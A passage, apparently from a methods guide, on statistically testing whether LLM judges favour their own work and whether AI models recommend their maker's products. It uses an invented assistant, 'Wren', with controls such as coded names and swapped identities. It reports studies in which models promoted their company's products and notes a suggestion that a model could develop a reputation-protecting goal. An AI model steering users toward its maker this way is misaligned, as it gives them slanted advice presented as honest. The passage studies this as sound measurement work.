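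Excluding them was reasonable. A judge that barely distinguishes between good and bad work can't show whether it treats its own work differently, and that reason for excluding it applies whatever the result. The same exclusion also barely changed the effect of the labels, which went from 0.43 to 0.47 points. But Chae and colleagues do not give a cutoff fixed in advance, and excluding just two judges is enough to change the main result.

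When the analysis let the self effect vary between all ten judges, the estimate was still 0.181, but the 95 percent interval widened from (0.13, 0.23) to (−0.08, 0.44). The narrower interval comes from assuming that every judge has the same self effect, and the wider one from treating the ten judges as a sample. Their self effects had a standard deviation of 0.41, and the resulting standard error of 0.41/√10 = 0.13 accounts for nearly all of the wider interval's width. If the paper had to choose one main result, I would choose this one because it does not depend on the exclusion.

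It gives no clear evidence of an average self effect, but it does not rule out one as large as the effect of the labels.

Researchers can avoid this kind of dispute by writing the exclusion rule before they collect the scores. The rule might exclude any judge for which more than 80 percent of the scores it gives other models' work fall on two neighbouring numbers. Since the rule doesn't use the judge's scores for its own work, favouritism can't influence which judges remain. Researchers should still report the result with and without the excluded judges.

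### Whether many studies add up

Simonsohn did not accept the number of name studies as evidence for implicit egotism. Averaging studies reduces random error but does not reduce a bias they all share. Suppose there is no real effect, but a confound adds 5 points to every study, and each study has a standard error of 4 points. One study gives 5 points with an interval of about 8 either side, which includes zero. Sixteen studies together have a standard error of 4/√16 = 1, so they give 5 points with an interval of about 2 either side. This interval excludes zero, so the confound now looks like a real effect.

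Newman and colleagues take the opposite view of the name research. They accept that a reader might suspect researchers of picking favourable results, but reply that much of the evidence is not open to this objection and that converging evidence keeps appearing. They have a good argument for relying on converging evidence, because if the studies have unrelated flaws, it would be a coincidence for all of them to err in the same direction. For example, brides changing their surnames can't explain a surplus of dentists called Dennis, and the retirement of many Walters can't explain marriages between people called Patel.

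In the name studies, though, the flaws were less independent than they seemed. People with similar names often have a similar age, ancestry or birthplace, which tends to produce extra matches in many settings. Researchers may also be less likely to pursue a study in which a confound hides the effect. Varied designs are most persuasive when at least one removes the suspected flaw, as the hurricane study did by using names unrelated to the donors.

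The 72 experiments by Lehr and colleagues also overlap as evidence, because most of them use the word-pairing task and so share any flaw in it. The experiments with an invented model, Kingo, remove familiarity with the name but keep the same task. The advice experiments change the task, so they are more useful than another set of word pairings would be.

### Many tests and plans made in advance

Researchers who test 26 letters that have no effect, using the usual 5 percent threshold, have roughly a 74 percent chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each letter would need a p-value below .0019. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. For ten tests, it compares the smallest p-value with .05/10, the next with .05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. Chae and colleagues used it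 for the raw differences between judges' scores for their own sets and for other sets. Three judges scored their own sets significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower.

Nelson and Simmons could reasonably say that they had predicted an effect only for K and so did not need to correct for 26 tests. The other letters are still useful as placebos. Using the original method, McCullough and McWilliams found significant differences for eight letters. Players with the initial O struck out less often than other players, and this difference was slightly larger than the increase for K players. Nobody had a theory about O, and differences of this size evidently occur for reasons unrelated to the scorers' symbol for a strikeout.

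A study of self-preference can involve ten judges, five qualities and several ways of handling refusals, which gives researchers many opportunities to find an effect by chance. They can limit this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main comparison, the prompts or the method of choosing them, the exclusion rules and the analysis before collecting data. Ferguson, Carter and Hassin, in a commentary published alongside Monin and Oppenheimer's, agree that preregistration stops researchers from making up hypotheses after the fact. But they argue that data can be surprising and that plans should leave room for further analyses, as long as these are described openly. Readers can then give those extra results less weight.

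Preregistration does not remove confounds. If Pelham and his colleagues had preregistered their count of dentists, they would have found the same surplus of dentists named Dennis, for the same reasons.

### Null results from too few prompts

Too few prompts can also hide a real preference. Suppose a judge's preference for its own answers varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a researcher tests ten prompts. Even with unlimited runs of each prompt, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 7 points either side of the average. An average of 2 points would not be statistically significant, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 9 points.

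For an 80 percent chance of detecting a preference at the 5 percent level, the approximate number of prompts is

prompts needed = (2.8 × standard deviation between prompts/smallest preference worth detecting)²

With a standard deviation of 10 points, a researcher needs about 32 prompts to detect a 5-point preference and 196 to detect a 2-point preference.

To conclude that a judge is fair, researchers should first decide how much bias they can tolerate, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit is 3 points in either direction, an interval from −2 to 2 supports the conclusion, but one from −5 to 9 is too wide to support it, and the researchers need more prompts.

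## A complete check, worked with numbers: does an assistant recommend itself?

People ask AI assistants which assistant to use, and the companies behind them have an interest in the answer. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank their own companies' products against competitors'. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational questions. Each product's expected rank came from its benchmark results. Models from all three companies ranked their own products higher than expected, by 0.2 positions, and OpenAI's did so most strongly. A model would produce a gap of 0.2 if it moved its own product up one place in one of every five rankings.

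Benchmarks control for differences in product quality, but not for fame. If every model ranks ChatGPT above its benchmark position because so many people write about it, OpenAI's models will seem to favour themselves even if they rank ChatGPT exactly where other models do.

Fame explains less well why all three companies' models did this. If the models shared one ranking of these companies' products, a product could move up only by pushing another down, so at least one company's models would have seemed to rank their own products fairly or even too low. This doesn't hold if the ranking also includes lesser-known companies, which could lose places to all three. To find out how much of the 0.2 is particular to a company's own models, one would compare how OpenAI's models rank an OpenAI product with how the other two companies' models rank it. The audit collected both kinds of ranking.

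Earlier figures were reported without an expected rate to compare them with. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models questions designed to provoke favouritism and counted the answers that made the model's own company or product look better. The rate was 64 percent for GPT-4 and 1 percent for Mistral 7B. But GPT-4 was one of the strongest models of its time and Mistral 7B was a small one, so an honest adviser would also have praised GPT-4 more often.

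### An invented assistant called Wren

The products and figures in this example are invented. Wren is an AI assistant that competes with Heron, Plover and Teal. A researcher writes 40 prompt templates, each about a different person who needs an assistant, such as a teacher marking essays or a shopkeeper doing the accounts. In every prompt, the researcher includes a fact sheet on each of the four products and asks for one recommendation. The system prompt identifies the model as Wren, as it does on the company's website. The researcher runs each template 25 times, and the model recommends Wren in 460 of the 1,000 answers, or 46 percent.

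The fact sheets appear in random order because position alone can change which one a model picks. In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish gave models identical proposals from four AI vendors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first or last one 70 percent of the time.

For the moment, let's treat the invented percentages as exact and ignore sampling error.

### 25 percent or 38 percent

Equal shares would give Wren 25 percent, so R = 46/25 = 1.84. This supports the weakest of the four claims, that the model chooses its own product more often than the alternatives. The researcher may report the 46 percent and the 1.84, but Wren might be the best product for most of these people.

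The researcher therefore gives the same prompts to several models from companies that make none of the four products. These models recommend Wren 38 percent of the time. R falls to 46/38 = 1.21, and the surplus falls from 21 points to 8. The other 13 points come from something that also influences unaffiliated models, whether Wren's quality or its fame.

The comparison models should come from labs with no competing product. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, and other labs' models named it in 15 percent. But some of those other labs make assistants too. If their models favour their own, the 15 percent is lower than a neutral model's rate would be, and the 77-point gap overstates how much Anthropic's models favour Claude. The same survey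 found no favouritism towards the labs' other products. Google's models recommended Chrome and Google's search engine less often than other labs' models did.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, asked ten models to write code that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, where the model's own company or a close partner sold one of the options. From the rate at which each model chose that company's service, they subtracted the rate for unaffiliated models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Six of the ten models had a significant excess, the largest being 18.8 points. When the models built whole ten-file projects, the largest excess was 39.2 points. The significant excesses stayed positive whichever of the three comparison models the researchers used. This check is worth copying when there are so few comparison models.

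Unaffiliated models can still have acquired brand preferences from the model under test. Parikh followed Tulu 3, an open model whose developers trained it on answers that GPT-4o had rated. During that training, its choices shifted by about 8 points towards brands that GPT-4o recommends, although the training data contained almost no brand recommendations. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 14. If some of the comparison models had been trained on Wren's ratings in this way, they might recommend Wren too often. The 38 percent would then be too high and the 8-point excess too small.

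With this baseline, the researcher can report that the model recommends Wren 8 points more often than unaffiliated models do. The difference could still come from the product features listed in the fact sheets. A company that cares about long documents might build an assistant that handles them well and also train its model to value that ability in any product.

### Codes in place of names

Next, the researcher replaces the four names with codes such as K7 and M2, picking new ones for each prompt. The model now recommends Wren 39 percent of the time, and the comparison models do so 37 percent of the time. The excess is now 2 points, so 6 of the original 8 points depend on the name.

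Removing a brand's name properly also means removing other details that could identify it. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, had models rank real product pages from the Italian market, and changed one page in each set of five. They defined the page's "signature" as everything that could identify the brand, including the names of the product and its technologies, the product codes and the web address. With the facts unchanged, the page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one.

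A fact sheet for an AI assistant may contain similar clues, such as an unusual price or the name of a feature. The researcher should show the model the coded sheets separately and ask which product each describes. If the model often identifies Wren, the remaining 2 points could still come from recognition. If it does no better than guessing, they more likely come from a difference in what the models value.

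To choose which page to change, Monaco and colleagues first had the models rank the unaltered pages. They then picked the one with an average rank closest to third, so that its rank could rise or fall. Wren's 38 percent also leaves room to move either way.

The researcher can now report that about three-quarters of the excess depends on showing the product's name, but cannot yet conclude that it depends on the name being the model's own.

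### The same test on a travel app

A model with no connection to a product can still recommend it because its name is familiar. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. With no preference among brands, the models would have chosen the real one 10 percent of the time. They chose it in all 670 trials, the highest R possible in that design. But a slightly better rating was enough to offset this advantage. In further tests, an invented brand matched the real one once its rating was about 0.08 of a star higher.

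The researcher needs to know how much this model's answers depend on familiar names in general, so the invented test continues with four travel apps. One of them, Linnet, has no connection with Wren's maker, and its name is about as common in ordinary text as "Wren". The table shows the percentage of prompts in which the models recommend each product.

| Product and models | With names | With codes | Gain from the name |
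|---|---|---|---|
| Wren, its own model | 46 | 39 | 7 |
| Wren, comparison models | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Difference for Wren | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Linnet, Wren's model | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| Linnet, comparison models | 29 | 27 | 2 |
| Difference for Linnet | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Wren's model gives a familiar name more weight than the comparison models do, even when the product is a travel app. This accounts for 4 of Wren's 6 points and leaves 2. The 4 is the right figure to subtract because Wren's 6 points already allow for the effect of names on the comparison models. Subtracting Linnet's full gain of 6 would remove part of that effect twice.

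The subtraction assumes that a familiar name has the same influence in both markets. Chu and Hou's results give reason to doubt this, because the known brand dominated when the products were identical and lost most of its advantage when they differed. If the travel apps are harder to tell apart than the assistants, a familiar name will influence the choice of app more, and 4 points will be too much to subtract. The researcher should choose apps whose fact sheets differ about as much as the assistants' do, and preferably test several.

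The permitted statement is that the model gives Wren's name an advantage about 2 points larger than familiarity would predict.

### Telling the model that it is Heron

The researcher returns to the original prompts, with all names visible, and changes only the identity in the system prompt. These are the recommendations, in percent.

| Recommended product | Model told it is Wren | Model told it is Heron |
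|---|---|---|
| Wren | 46 | 44 |
| Heron | 20 | 22 |
| Plover | 19 | 19 |
| Teal | 15 | 15 |

Two points have moved from Wren to Heron, as we would expect if the model favours whichever product the prompt says is its own. Wren still scores 6 points higher than it does with the comparison models. According to the earlier tests, 4 of those points come from its familiar name and 2 from the contents of the fact sheet, and the new identity changes neither.

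Lehr and colleagues found almost complete reversals when they changed GPT-4o's identity in a word-pairing task, but that task included no facts about the products. When the prompt includes fact sheets, the model can also base its choice on those facts, so a much smaller shift would be unsurprising.

If the percentages were exact, the researcher could report that the assigned identity changes the recommendation rate by 2 percentage points. This would support the ownership claim and count against a stable self. It would also make "the assistant recommends itself 46 percent of the time" a very misleading summary of the experiment.

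### Forty templates and 1,000 answers

The percentages are not exact. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the 46 percent would be

√(0.46 × 0.54/1,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 points

The 8-point excess over the comparison models would then be about five standard errors from zero, which looks conclusive.

But the answers come from 40 templates, and wording matters a great deal in this kind of task. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, compared pairs of brand lists and measured the share of all the brands in each pair that appeared on both lists. The share was 50 to 61 percent when both lists came from the same prompt, and 29 percent when the prompts differed slightly in wording, such as asking for the "best" or the "top" software of some kind.

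Suppose that ρ is 0.3 in the Wren data. With 25 runs of each template, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, and the standard error becomes

1.6 × √8.2 = 4.5 points

The excess is now about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the researcher may report an estimated excess of 8 points but can't claim to have shown that an excess exists. The company also can't advertise the result as proof of fairness, because the data are compatible with an excess of 15 points.

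This calculation treats the 38 percent as known, but it comes from a handful of models and has its own error. Every model answers the same 40 templates, so subtracting their rates template by template can reduce the error. A full analysis would do this and then resample whole templates, which doesn't require assuming a value for ρ. Monaco and colleagues calculated their intervals in a similar way, drawing prompts at random 1,000 times and keeping all the answers to each prompt together.

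If the 1,000 answers came from 100 templates run ten times each, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and an 8-point excess would be 2.6 standard errors from zero.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a rule for choosing the number of runs from a small pilot experiment:

runs per template = 4 × variance within templates/variance between templates

With ρ = 0.3, the rule gives 4 × 0.7/0.3, or about nine runs per template. With that many runs, 80 percent of the variation in the templates' averages reflects real differences between them. A researcher who cares only about the overall average should use fewer runs per template and more templates. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the results behind them turned out to come from synthetic data, and the corrected version withdraws them. The protocol is part of a commercial product from Żatuchin's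 company. The rule follows from the definition of reliability, so anyone can check it.

The 2-point identity shift is much harder to establish than the 8-point excess. Even with the same templates under both identities, and even if the new identity has the same effect in every template, the standard error of the shift is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.46 × 0.54/1,000) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

The shift is therefore about one standard error from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size, the researcher would need about 6,800 answers under each identity, and more if the effect varies between templates. The split into 2 points for the facts, 4 for familiarity and 2 for identity is useful for planning the next experiment, but it would be wrong to publish it as a finding from this one.

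### What the report may say

A researcher who ran the test through the API should say so in the main result, because people who use the website may get different advice. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT's and Gemini's websites and, a fraction of a second later, to their APIs. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12 percent of the web domains they displayed as sources, and Gemini's shared 15 percent. The websites also often recommended different products when the researchers repeated a question.

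The report should also name the model version and leave open why its training produced any favouritism. Finke and Casper found that, at each of the four companies whose models had favoured their own maker, the newest models were the least partial. They suggest that a company might deliberately or accidentally train its model to protect the company's reputation, or that the model might develop this goal by itself. Their data can't show which explanation is right, and neither could the test of Wren.

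The table lists what a researcher could claim from each result. Every row except the last two applies only if the test included enough templates to establish the pattern.

| Result pattern | Claim it permits | Next control |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends its own product more often than an equal share. | It chooses its own product more often than the average alternative. | Give the same prompts to unaffiliated models. |
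| Unaffiliated models recommend the product just as often. | The models share a preference for the product, and this model adds nothing to it. | Compare the recommendations with outside verdicts on quality. |
| The model recommends the product more often than unaffiliated models do. | The model has an excess preference for the product, from an unknown cause. | Replace the names with codes. |
| The excess remains with codes. | The excess does not require a visible name. | Test whether the model can identify the coded product, and which features it values. |
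| The excess disappears with codes. | The excess depends on the name. | Test an equally common name on an unrelated product. |
| The unrelated name gains just as much. | Familiarity is enough to explain the excess. | Use invented names and assign one to the model at random. |
| The model's own name gains more. | Something besides the name's frequency adds to the preference. | Change the identity in the system prompt. |
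| The favour moves to the rival named in the prompt. | The assigned identity affects the recommendation. | Ask what an employee of that rival would recommend. |
| The favour stays with the model's real product. | The preference does not depend on the assigned identity. It could come from product training or a stable self. | Test other tasks and the company's other products. |
| The interval includes zero and also includes a bias large enough to matter. | The test has established neither favouritism nor fairness. | Add templates before adding runs. |
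| The whole interval lies within a limit set in advance. | Any bias is too small to matter for the stated use. | Repeat the test on the public website and with each new version. |
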